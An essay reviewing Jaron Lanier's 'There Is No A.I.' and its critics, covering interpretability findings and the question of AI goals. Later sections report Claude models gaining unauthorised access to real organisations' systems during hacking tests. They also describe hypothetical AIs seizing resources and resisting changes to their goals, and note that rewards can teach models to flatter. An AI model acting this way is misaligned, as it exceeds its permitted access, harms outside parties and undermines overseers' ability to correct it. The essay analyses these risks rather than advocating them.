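# Jaron Lanier's New Yorker essay "There Is No A.I." (2023) and its reception

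## What does Lanier argue in "There Is No A.I."?

The American computer scientist Jaron Lanier published "There Is No A.I." in The New Yorker in April 2023. The essay is about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models to predict what comes next in vast amounts of text, and the models can then write, answer questions and carry out tasks. Lanier argues that they are a new form of collaboration among people, and that it is harmful to think of them as a new kind of being. He also wants their output to stay connected to the people whose work it draws on, an idea he calls data dignity.

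Lanier, born in 1960, is best known as a founder of virtual reality. He joined Atari at 23 and went on to develop some of the first headsets and gloves. He later became a prominent critic of his own industry, especially of social media, which he has urged people to quit. He has worked at Microsoft since 2006, as its Prime Unifying Scientist. In a May 2023 interview about the essay, he told Florence Read of the online magazine UnHerd that he and the company had reached an "accord" under which he has something like academic freedom and does not speak for Microsoft.

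The essay came out amid public concern about the pace of AI development. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its strongest model, in March. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By early May it had more than 27,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

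### How developers make a large language model

Lanier's argument starts with where these programs come from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides their development into stages. Developers and data workers first gather text, and often images and audio, from across the internet. They then remove duplicates and harmful material and format the rest as training data, which a program can learn from.

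The next step is pre-training. The program is a network of simple units, loosely inspired by neurons, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between them. When the program incorrectly predicts what comes next in a text, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make a better prediction more likely. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. By the end, the network has learned many regularities, from word associations to the style of 19th-century Romantic verse. Researchers call the patterns of activity that stand for these regularities internal representations.

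The developers then refine the model in post-training. They may train it further on specialised data, or ask people to judge its answers and then reward the kinds they prefer. For mathematics and programming, they can reward correct answers. Finally, they build the model into a product with a chat window, filters and access to the web.

People write the training material, sort it, and judge the results. Lanier is concerned mainly with the writers and artists whose work is in the training data.

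### From mash-up to collaboration

Lanier argues that a model recombines what people have already made. Goforth's *Think of AI as a tool* quotes his comparison of GPT-4 to "something like a version of Wikipedia" with much more data, "mashed together using statistics". Lanier likewise describes an image generator as something like an online image search with a system for combining the pictures. Mash-ups are not new, but in a passage quoted by NAB Amplify, a site for the broadcasting industry, Lanier says developers can now steer the mixing and keep it within limits, which makes the output useful and often impressive.

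(The comparison is loose. Wikipedia stores its articles. A finished model has its weights, and can answer without looking anything up.)

Lanier reasons that if the output is recombined human work, the whole system can be seen as a social collaboration like Wikipedia, where many people who have never met contribute to a single thing. He presented this at Berkeley in September 2023 as a reversal of foreground and background. UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023) describes the usual view as treating the AI itself as a participant or collaborator, whereas Lanier treats the people who supplied the data as the participants.

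He thinks the usual picture does practical damage because it hides those people, and with them the most useful explanation of what a model does. When an early chatbot turned strange or menacing in conversation, someone who believed in an alien mind could only wonder what it wanted, while Lanier would look for the human material behind the outburst. He suggested to UnHerd that the bot might have been parodying a soap opera or fan fiction. Treating AI as an alien intelligence, he said, "reduces our choices and has a way of paralysing us".

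It may also lower our standards. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, proposed a test that a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell it from a person. Lanier objects that a pass doesn't show whether the machine has become clever or the judge has become stupid.

Lanier concludes that people should treat the models as tools. In the wording NAB Amplify quotes, he recommends proceeding "under the assumption that there is no such thing as AI", which is more careful than the essay's title. The difference matters because an assumption can be worth adopting whether or not it is true.

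### What the models are, and how to think about them

Lanier makes a descriptive claim, that a large language model is recombined human work, and a pragmatic one, that people will handle the technology better if they think of it as a collaboration. A reader could accept either claim without the other. For example, someone might grant that everything a model writes derives from human text and still want regulators to treat it as an independent actor, much as the law treats a corporation as a person. Someone who believes that a model has ideas of its own might still find it healthier to call it a tool.

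In the UnHerd interview, Lanier mainly makes what he calls "a pragmatic argument", describing the collaboration view as "equally valid, but actionable". This is a weaker claim than the title "There Is No A.I." suggests. He claims even less about consciousness. He says nobody can prove that another person has inner experience or settle the question for a machine, so belief either way is a matter of faith. He recommends placing that faith in people, because people are more likely to be harmed where others do not believe in them. He likens this to the argument attributed to Pascal that one might as well believe in God in case God exists, although he does not accept Pascal's own version.

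But Lanier also makes factual claims, which researchers can test by looking inside the models. Later in the same interview he says of the models that "there's no fundamental representation inside these things", and that we have to accept this as reality. In the passage that Goforth reproduces, he calls social collaboration "the most accurate way" to understand what the industry is building. His pragmatic claim also depends partly on facts. Its main attraction is that people could explain a model's behaviour by tracing it to human sources, and this helps only if the behaviour comes from identifiable sources and somebody can find them.

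Read asked Lanier whether calling the technology human is just a way to comfort ourselves. Lanier answered that the mystical view is the comfortable one because it lets people sit back in awe, while his own demands much more work from engineers and regulators. He pointed to the two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, which killed hundreds of people. He said the flight-correction module was probably useful in itself, and blamed the crashes on the way Boeing sold it, the information the company withheld, the training and the documentation. In his view, a company that tells customers to trust a chatbot, or to date it, is making the same kind of mistake.

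### Extinction through misuse and confusion

In the essay, as NAB Amplify quotes it, Lanier allows that bad design and bad operation could "lead to our extinction". Semafor's *Artificial intelligence is not a threat to humans* (2023), a notice for an Al Jazeera interview, wrongly gives his position as "Humanity has nothing to fear." He had told UnHerd that people could use the new technologies to destroy themselves, and that he is "not anti-doomist".

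In each catastrophe Lanier describes, people are the cause, either through deliberate misuse or through confusion. As examples of misuse, he mentions Russia's fake accounts and, more worrying to him, the possibility that someone in China might exploit TikTok data on the morning of an invasion of Taiwan. He considers social media algorithms very simple, but thinks they made people slightly vainer, more paranoid and more irritable, which was enough to change politics. He thinks AI could have a similar but worse effect, and that "we could confuse ourselves into extinction with our own code", though only if we believed too much in the software's intelligence.

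Lanier rejects the idea that machines will outgrow us. In a March 2023 Guardian interview quoted in Futurism's *Insanity Nexus*, he called the idea of surpassing human ability "silly because it's made of human abilities". A car goes faster than a runner, he said, but nobody concludes that the car has become a better runner. This is a fair point about words, but it does less to address the fear itself, because a car can run a person over whatever anyone calls it. Lanier told UnHerd that outcomes like those in the *Terminator* films become "vanishingly unlikely" if people use the technology well and treat it as a human project. He reasons that people who think clearly about a tool make better decisions about it. He does not separately explain what would stop a capable system from doing damage when its operators think of it as a tool but still misjudge it.

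Lanier also declined to sign the pause letter because he disliked its picture of AI as something alien. Its drafters wrote of "ever more powerful digital minds" and asked whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Lanier thought this "fundamentally still mystified the technology". He asked what regulation would be good, and how anyone would define harm, if the technology is an alien entity. He and the drafters still agreed on one remedy, provenance systems, which record where a piece of data came from. The drafters wanted these to help tell real material from synthetic.

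Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also didn't sign the letter, but for a different reason. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, reports that he complained it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". In May 2023, Altman did sign a one-sentence letter from the Center for AI Safety that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

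### Data dignity

Lanier proposes "data dignity", an idea that predates the current models. It began, sometimes under the name "data as labor", as an alternative to users giving up their data in return for free search or social networking. In the essay, as quoted by NAB Amplify, he describes a world where digital material would usually stay linked to any makers who want to be credited. Under some versions of the proposal, those people would be paid when a model draws on their work, though calculating their shares is a hard technical problem.

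Lanier also presents the idea as a safety measure. He imagines a hostile government sending everyone convincing videos of their loved ones being tortured or abducted. Much of the data needed to fake such videos is already on social media. Chaos would follow, he writes, even if people soon learned that the videos were false. He therefore argues that digital information must have context: "Any collection of bits needs a history." By his account, a correction after the panic would come too late, so a record of origins would have to be so common, and so visible on every screen, that a video without one looked suspicious at first sight. That is a much larger undertaking than labelling the output of a few companies' models.

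### The same thesis before and since

Lanier had made much of this argument for years. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) responded to warnings from Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking by proposing that AI is more dangerous as "a fake thing" than it would be as a real one. He objected to the mythology, not to the algorithms, which he liked and had worked on. His main example was machine translation. Programmers tried and failed for decades to build it from dictionaries and a compact theory of language. It began to work when researchers in the 1990s matched new documents, phrase by phrase, against huge numbers of real translations. Because slang and current events keep changing, the services need new examples every day, which they take from millions of translators without asking or paying them. He wrote that translators are the opposite of buggy-whip makers, because their pay was collapsing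 while the machines still depended on their work.

Lanier also asks readers to imagine cheap, printable drones that kill people. He argues that it makes no difference whether terrorists, teenagers or an AI directs them, because the drones do the harm and society has to control them. He adds that no algorithm is yet good enough to direct them anyway. That claim is now dated, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents, systems that act in the world with limited human oversight, as increasingly capable, though still prone to basic errors. His argument about drones does not depend on this claim, but the claim was part of his reason for calling the worry about AI a distraction.

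Lanier (2023) wrote that "there is no AI" three months before the New Yorker essay, in "Oy, A.I.", an article for the Jewish magazine Tablet. He compared the models to the golden calf of the Bible, which people made and then worshipped. He contrasted them with the Talmud, which also combines the words of many generations but has a page layout that identifies each commentator. The article likens Wikipedia more to the calf than to the Talmud, because the site generally hides its contributors and presents "a perspective from nowhere", so his comparison of GPT-4 to Wikipedia in the later essay is not entirely favorable.

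Lanier has since softened his descriptive claim and widened his practical one. Asked about the essay in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, a December 2025 episode of the Beauty at Work podcast, he compared the two views of AI to an optical illusion that can be seen either way, and said there was "no absolute truth to one or the other". He now defended his own view by pointing to its benefits. He said users write better prompts if they ask what has worked for other people instead of treating AI as an oracle. His evidence was an anecdote about Microsoft customers who had tried this and found it worked, though the claim would be easy to test in an experiment. He also spoke of undergraduates who expect AI to make them useless. If models are made of human contributions, he argued, those students can look forward to paid work creating kinds of data that nobody has yet thought of.

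Lanier continued to make this argument in 2026. Boran (2026), in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, reports that he repeated the Wikipedia comparison on astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's podcast StarTalk, adding that the contributions to a language model have been far less voluntary and the people far less visible. Earlier, in an April lecture at Brown University, he had compared his proposal to scientific citation rather than to the Talmud or the marketplace. According to Brown University's *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI* (2026), he said scientists cite one another partly out of fairness, but also because without that chain "we can't have core reality".

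## How did AI researchers, safety advocates and critics respond?

Lanier's best-known supporter may be Sam Altman, although the only evidence is Lanier's word. Lanier told UnHerd that Altman "really liked" the essay and said he mostly agreed with it, but Lanier didn't mention which parts Altman rejected. Altman's signature on the extinction statement that same month doesn't show where they disagree, because Lanier also thinks people could destroy themselves with the technology. In a 2024 interview that NAB Amplify covered, Lanier said that plenty of people at Microsoft, where he works, wouldn't accept everything he says, though he named none of them.

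Jaron Lanier's website lists two published responses to the essay, by the journalists Connie Loizos in TechCrunch and Derek Robertson in Politico. Named AI researchers and safety advocates seem to have published very little in direct reply, and possibly nothing.

The AI research lab at the University of California, Berkeley, co-hosted Lanier's September 2023 talk on the essay. According to UCTV's summary, he outlined something close to a research programme, in which engineers would explain a model's behaviour by calculating how much particular inputs had influenced the result. Lanier hoped this would also give them more concrete ways to work on safety, fairness and alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people want. The invitation shows that the lab found the idea interesting, but not whether anyone there agreed with it.

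### An interviewer's doubts

Florence Read, who interviewed Lanier for UnHerd, asked the most searching public questions. She suspected that his argument was merely comforting, and Lanier replied by pointing to the work it requires. That only half answers her, because she wanted to know whether a new description of the technology would give people more power over it, and a description can require a great deal of work without giving anyone more control.

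Read also asked how people could "demote" something that may already have more power than they do, when computers already rule much of daily life. Lanier replied that this was the wrong way to see it, because the software is simple and people decide how it fits into society. But in the same answer he complained about the political damage from social media algorithms, and if simple software can do that much harm, its simplicity is not very reassuring.

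Lanier was more persuasive about music. He agreed with Read that Spotify had almost wiped out independent musicians, but he blamed a business model that demotes the musician and elevates the platform, not the movement of music over the internet. This supports his view that the arrangements around a technology often matter more than the technology itself. It also shows how hard those arrangements are to change, since by his own account he objected strenuously when file copying began and the industry went ahead anyway.

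### Lanier and Tallinn on Al Jazeera

In September 2023, Steve Clemons, the host of Al Jazeera's *The Bottom Line*, interviewed Jaan Tallinn and then Lanier in separate episodes. Tallinn is a programmer who helped to build Skype and later co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. He argued that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Semafor's notice presents Lanier as offering "a totally different take", in which humanity has nothing to fear.

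That summary misstates both Lanier's view and his disagreement with people like Tallinn. They differ over how extinction might come about and whether it helps to picture the technology as a separate being. A viewer who relied on the notice would think the two men were arguing about whether there is any danger at all.

### The objection from badly specified goals

The most recent detailed replies to Lanier from the safety side are among the 2014 responses to his earlier piece, "The Myth of AI". Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas, published the piece that November. Its editor, John Brockman, invited comments of up to 500 words on the piece or the wider topic, and 18 people contributed. They wrote years before ChatGPT, and some barely addressed Lanier. But his central claim was already that the mythology of AI does more harm than the algorithms, so their objections are also relevant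 to the later essay.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, made the most important contribution. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), he conceded that many arguments for worrying about AI were bad, including crude extrapolations from the growth of computing power and stories in which machines spontaneously become conscious and evil. He complained that many other contributors were answering those arguments and ignoring better ones.

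Russell himself worried about machines that make very good decisions. He called a decision good if its expected results scored highly on a utility function, a formula that ranks possible outcomes. A human designer presumably supplies the formula, and it may not match what people value, which is very hard to define. Russell wrote that when a system's objective depends on only *k* of the *n* variables it can affect, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

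For example, suppose a power company puts a program in charge of a dam and scores it only on the electricity it generates, though the company also wants the river downstream to stay healthy. The program's choices affect both the electricity and the river, but only the electricity is scored, so *n* is 2 and *k* is 1. The program will keep ruining the river for as long as doing so generates more electricity. Russell compared this kind of failure to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

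He added that a sufficiently capable system would try to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, developed this point in its reply to the Edge discussion, *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014). The psychologist Steven Pinker, an Edge contributor, had objected that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. MIRI agreed with him that intelligence is different from wanting power, and dismissed the idea of a machine despot as anthropomorphism.

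MIRI's example is an AI whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It could calculate more digits by turning all available resources into computers. It would also have a reason to remove threats to the calculation, such as rival AIs or humans who can build nuclear bombs. It would resist changes to its goal, because it would calculate fewer digits if its goal changed. MIRI argued that the same reasoning applies to almost any goal.

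This is a serious problem for Lanier because the argument doesn't depend on the machine being alive, conscious or a person. Calling the program at the dam a tool, or a collaboration among its engineers, doesn't stop it from ruining the river.

Russell's worry about objectives applies fairly directly to large language models. Their developers don't write down a formula for everything they want, but in post-training they reward some answers over others, and a reward can leave out something important. If the people judging the answers prefer flattery to accuracy, for example, a model can learn to flatter. MIRI's worry about seizing resources applies only if the system also pursues a goal persistently and can plan well enough to get around the people in its way.

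### Does it matter what is controlling the drones?

MIRI also replied to Lanier by name, though only in an aside. In his killer drone example, Lanier had said the danger was in the actuator, the part of a machine that acts on the physical world, and had called the AI component "only ambiguously there and of little importance". MIRI compared this to saying that humans rule the planet because of their actuators and not their intelligence.

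Lanier has a point about the drones, since a ban on them would help whether the threat came from terrorists or from software. But this argument is hard to extend to every dangerous device. Russell noted that a capable system might be connected through the internet to billions of screens and most of our infrastructure. Society can't ban those, and their effects depend heavily on who or what is making the decisions. Lanier's later examples, such as faked videos and social media feeds, also do their damage through ordinary screens.

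Russell opened his reply with a warning that bears on Lanier's remark that no algorithm could yet direct such drones. He recalled that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell said this doesn't prove AI will end the world, but he thought it was enough to have a convincing argument that the possibility was more than infinitesimal.

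The case for safety work also did not depend on the technology arriving soon. MIRI's reply cited a survey in which leading AI scientists gave a median date of 2050 for an even chance of human-level AI, and its author put more weight on later dates than they did. He wanted work to begin early because he expected the safety problem to take several decades to solve.

In Gizmodo's *The Myth of AI Is More Harmful Than AI Itself*, science writer George Dvorsky responded much more briefly to the 2014 piece. He called Lanier's argument provocative, but insisted that there was "nothing 'fake' about AI posing an existential risk". He hoped that such discussions wouldn't distract people from work that could prevent a catastrophe. Lanier had made the opposite complaint, that fear of AI distracts people from controlling dangerous machines. Dvorsky didn't argue his position in detail, so the replies from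 Russell and MIRI remain the ones that Lanier most needs to answer.

### Lanier's answer

Lanier answers that how people think about a technology affects which remedies they can see. In a passage of the New Yorker essay reproduced by Longreads, a site that recommends long articles, he says that mythologizing AI makes people more likely to operate it badly. He notes that cars, bridges and buildings can hurt people, yet we have built a civilization on engineering. He believes people make such things safe by taking responsibility for them, and that nobody can engineer an "occult object" well. He writes that seeing AI as a collaboration "gives us access to the engine room, which is made of people".

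This point has some merit. Russell himself proposed an engineering solution, in which AI researchers would stop pursuing intelligence for its own sake and build systems that are provably aligned with human values, much as fusion researchers treat containment as part of their job. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool could accept that programme. Lanier's view may even help people remember that a person chose the system's objective and could have chosen a different one.

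But the people Lanier sees behind A.I. are mainly those who supplied the data. If a chatbot starts talking like a soap-opera villain, tracing its words to fan fiction might well explain why. At the dam, the company left the river out of the program's objective, and tracing the program's behaviour to the people who wrote its training data wouldn't reveal that mistake. Lanier could reply that the engineers who set the objective are part of the collaboration too. That seems right, but then his advice amounts to telling engineers to choose objectives carefully, which was Russell's starting point.

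Lanier's case is weaker still when he makes a stronger claim. USC Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, an undated article that appears to be his, allows that AI could do great harm through campaigns of deepfakes, but "only if we insist on mystifying AI". His own comparison with the Boeing 737 Max counts against that "only". As far as anyone knows, everyone at Boeing treated the flight-correction module as a piece of equipment, not an alien intelligence, and two aircraft still crashed.

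MIRI's reply gives a similar example, in which automated trading programs nearly bankrupted the firm Knight Capital faster than any human could react. Lanier could fairly call this another case of people deploying software badly, but it's hard to see how mystification contributed.

The essay's more modest claim, that mystifying AI makes accidents more likely, is plausible and testable. For instance, researchers could check whether teams who describe a system as a tool catch more of its faults than teams who describe it as an agent with its own aims. Lanier cites no such test in his answer, and the result might not favour him, since people who are sure that a system is only a tool may watch it less closely.

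### Reception in 2025 and 2026

More recent coverage has been friendlier and has come mostly from journalists and host institutions. In a Vox introduction that also appears as QOSHE's *Will AI become God?* (2025), Sean Illing wrote that Lanier stands out among the many voices on AI and called his position somewhat controversial.

In April 2026 Lanier drew a standing-room-only audience at Brown University, where a centre for theoretical physics co-sponsored his lecture. He said he was "kind of down with" the technology itself but objected to the culture, economics and politics around it. He still described the view he opposes as belief in a "super alien angel" that will save us or kill us. Many people do talk about AI that way, but Russell's argument doesn't depend on that belief, and people who reject the belief would still face the problem of the dam.

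In July, the columnist Marie Boran wrote that Lanier's old warnings about the economics of the internet now read "like prophecy". Boran also reported his view that AI developers believe they are making a god because they are young, highly paid and inclined to think they're the centre of the universe. Lanier admitted he had been much the same at 20. His explanation may be true of many developers, but it has no bearing on whether their systems are dangerous.

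Boran was also impressed by Lanier's claim that security, quality and hallucination (when a model confidently states falsehoods) become manageable problems once people open the "black box" and find human work inside. She didn't ask an AI researcher about this claim. She also reported that chatbots now write fluent defences of data dignity because they were trained on so much writing about it, which amused Lanier.

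## Is "a collaboration of people" an accurate description of a large language model?

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is the closest academic counterpart to Lanier's description. It argues that the debate over whether these models are intelligent agents rests on a misconception, and compares them instead with libraries, print, markets and bureaucracies. Its four authors come from political science, psychology, statistics and sociology.

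A library is a cultural technology in Farrell and colleagues' sense because it gives people access to what others have written. A market is a social technology. Someone buying bread doesn't need to know about the harvest, the cost of diesel or the baker's rent, because the price of the loaf sums these up, though it leaves out a good deal, such as pollution. Farrell and colleagues think a large model is both kinds of technology. It condenses an unmanageable amount of human writing into something smaller and less complete, and it lets people rework the result, for example by turning an ornate passage into plain language.

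They also count people whom Lanier tends to overlook, including the tens of thousands of workers who rate the models' answers during development and the users who contribute knowledge through their prompts. On this account, a person who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the raters.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, come closer still to Lanier's wording when they write that users have the illusion of dealing with just the machine "and not an assemblage of people". They seem to have reached this view independently of Lanier. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, credits the idea to Gopnik, says he has been repeating it for years, and doesn't mention Lanier.

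The literary scholar Ted Underwood, in *A more interesting upside of AI*, agrees with part of this. He doubts that "super-intelligence" is a good way to think about AI's social effects, partly because people will keep disagreeing and want independent, legally responsible people to argue things out. But he takes no position on whether today's methods could lead to general intelligence, and he thinks "cultural technology" has wrongly come across as a put-down. He points out that writing began as a record of speech and later made possible the novel, the index and the scientific paper. He expects that models could also lead to new forms of culture.

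A model can be a collaboration of people and something else as well, just as a company is a collaboration of people that also pursues profits. When Lanier denies that the models are a new kind of being, he conflates where a system's abilities come from with whether it acts towards goals and whether it has experiences. The answer to the first question doesn't settle the other two. A child gets language, arithmetic and most other knowledge from other people, and nobody concludes that the child has no aims or feelings.

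### Do the models represent ideas?

Lanier told UnHerd in 2023 that the GPT programs "don't actually represent ideas". This is the easiest of his factual claims to test, because researchers can look for an internal representation, change it, and see whether the output changes to match.

There was already some evidence against him. Two months before the interview, *Against LLM Reductionism* (Grunewald, 2023) described an experiment on a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. The experimenters found a pattern inside the model that matched the state of the board. When they edited the pattern mid-game, the model's predictions of the next move changed accordingly. But Othello has simple, fixed rules, and a sceptic could reasonably have doubted that anything similar happened in a model trained on the whole internet.

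Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran such tests on a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered Austin. It might have memorised a similar sentence or worked in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

A model's individual neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. So the researchers trained a second network to imitate part of the model using 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept. In this imitation, they could trace how features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour the word Austin.

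That was still a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by intervening on that model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that led it to name a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that stood for California. When they went back to the Dallas sentence and turned the Texas features down and the California features up, the model answered Sacramento.

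This is very hard to explain if nothing inside the model stands for Texas. (Lanier's picture isn't entirely wrong even here, since the researchers found that a memorised shortcut from Dallas to Austin was at work alongside the two-step route.)

A second experiment is more directly relevant to the word "ideas". The team asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then replaced the features for size with features for heat taken from an English sentence. In each language, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in that language, so the features they had moved weren't tied to an English word.

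With these methods, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those, they estimate that they captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. By December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its original goal of explaining models completely. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that newer tools that translate internal activity into text are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which its members explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Cammarata is more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers can now understand most neurons even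 in models with trillions of weights, though he calls this a working hypothesis.

But these limits don't help Lanier's argument much. He claimed that large language models contain no representation at all, so a few clear cases are enough to refute the claim, no matter how many prompts remain unexplained.

He may have meant "representation" in a deeper sense, since he said in the same answer that nobody knows what meaning is. If a representation must include whatever human understanding includes, then swapping Texas for California doesn't prove that a model has one. But his claim then no longer predicts anything about what models can or can't do. The collaboration view doesn't depend on that claim. Farrell and Shalizi accept that these networks form complex internal representations, and add that some may not correspond to any human concept.

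### Do they only recombine human work?

A small finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests that Lanier's mash-up description is only partly right. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to add 36 and 59, they found two processes running in parallel inside it. One estimated that the sum was near 92, while the other worked out that it ended in 5. Together these gave 95.

When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, in which you add the 6 and the 9 and carry the 1. That explanation is a mash-up in Lanier's sense, because many people have written it down and the model had learned to repeat it. But the model had actually used a different method, which, as far as anyone can tell, training arrived at because it worked.

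Grunewald gives a clearer example. Researchers trained a tiny network on addition that wraps around, like the hours on a 113-hour clock. For a long time the network did well only on the sums it had practised. Then it suddenly became accurate on new ones too. The researchers found that it was using trigonometry to turn addition into rotation around a circle. Its training data consisted only of sums, so it had no human explanations to recombine.

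Large models also learn by trial and error when developers reward correct answers in post-training. Suppose the problem is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 391. The model writes fifty attempts. A short program multiplies the final numbers in each and finds that four attempts reached a correct answer, 17 and 23. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the steps in those four attempts more likely. Nobody has to write or even know a solution. Developers can use the same method for computer code, which they test by running it, and for mathematical proofs written in a form that a computer can check.

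Shalizi defends the cultural view by describing a language model as a statistical summary of its training text, designed to reproduce the patterns in that text. This describes pre-training well but fits training by trial and error less well, because the program that checks an answer does not test whether anyone would have written it that way. Shalizi acknowledges in a footnote that developers can deliberately aim for something other than the original patterns, and that the possibilities are huge.

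Training by trial and error still depends on people. A network that had never learned from human text would rarely produce an attempt worth rewarding, and people choose the problems and how answers are checked. Trial and error also works best when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics. No program can reliably tell whether a poem about grief is any good, so developers depend much more on human writing and human raters for poetry. Lanier's description is therefore more accurate for a model's poems than for its mathematics.

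Results in mathematics have become hard to describe as mash-ups. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and squashing the square into a rhombus made of two equilateral triangles gives five. He conjectured that, for large numbers of points, the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the model's disproof.

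Exhaustive search is an unlikely explanation for another result from the same summer, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture was a long-standing problem in algebra, and the counterexample was found with the help of Anthropic's model Fable. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

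Lanier could answer that such proofs still combine published techniques. They may well do so, but so do most proofs by human mathematicians, who also learned from other people's work. If "recombination" includes solving a problem that had defeated experts for decades, then the fact that a system recombines existing work doesn't show what it is unable to do.

The cultural view holds up better here than Lanier's. Markets and bureaucracies are made of people and still do things that no individual could. Shalizi made this point in 2025, and added that if large models could also achieve feats beyond individual minds, he had no idea what those would be. "Maybe we'll find out," he wrote. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture looks like a good candidate. The disproof also undercuts Lanier's remark that the idea of AI surpassing human ability is silly because AI is made of human abilities. A company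 is made of human abilities too, and it can still outdo each of its employees.

### Are they tools?

Lanier's remaining claim is that people should treat a model as a tool, not as "a creature". Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, makes the tool view more precise by defining an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention, and can regulate and reflect on its own actions. She says machines currently can't do this. She also rejects talk of AI as a collaborator, because collaboration requires partners of similar status. That objection doesn't apply to Lanier, because the collaborators he has in mind are all people.

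Shalizi goes further than Margaryan. He writes that language models don't plan and don't have goals even in the way a thermostat does. He says a model prompted to be an agent merely produces the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent.

Three weeks before Shalizi published this, Lindsey and colleagues had reported a small instance of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active before it began the second line, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point, and in 70% of cases the model wrote a line ending with the word they had chosen. This forethought is very modest, since it covers one line of verse and the team found planned words in only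 about half of the poems it examined, but Shalizi had denied that there was any.

The case that a model has goals is stronger once developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to a program that runs the commands it writes and returns the results. The model reads the results and writes another command, trying a different approach if one fails, until it finishes the task or gives up. A thermostat has a goal in the thin sense that it keeps adjusting what it does until the room reaches a set temperature, and an agent working through a task has a goal in at least that sense.

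Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real outside organisations during tests of their hacking ability. An outside partner had built the tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the real internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

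Lanier would rightly point to the people involved, who set the hacking tasks, removed the usual safeguards for the test, got the configuration wrong and gave the models false information about where they were. This resembles his account of the Boeing 737 Max crashes.

But Anthropic didn't blame only the surroundings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which covers the first three incidents and a separate one that the UK AI Security Institute reported, admits a failure of operational security. It also names two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task", which would be odd terms for describing a library catalogue.

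Shalizi could reply that the models were still only producing the text one would expect to follow a description of a hacker. That may be true, but the text consisted of working commands, and computers carried them out. It makes little difference to the owner of one of those computers whether the intruder had a goal or was just very good at continuing a story about someone with a goal. Russell's objection about badly specified objectives requires only that a system act as if it had a goal.

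The models can still be called tools. People build them, sell them and switch them on for their own purposes, and the models may lack agency in Margaryan's fuller sense, which includes reflection and moral responsibility. But a tool can also pursue goals, and one that picks its own next step needs a kind of supervision that a hammer doesn't.

### Does any of this bear on experience?

Very little of this evidence bears on whether a model has inner experience. The swapped states are evidence that a model represents Texas, and the cybersecurity incidents are evidence of goal-directed behaviour. But a road map also represents Texas, and a thermostat is goal-directed in a small way. Neither finding is a reason to think that a model feels anything, or that it doesn't. Lanier treats belief in another's inner experience as a matter of faith, and this evidence doesn't show that he is wrong.

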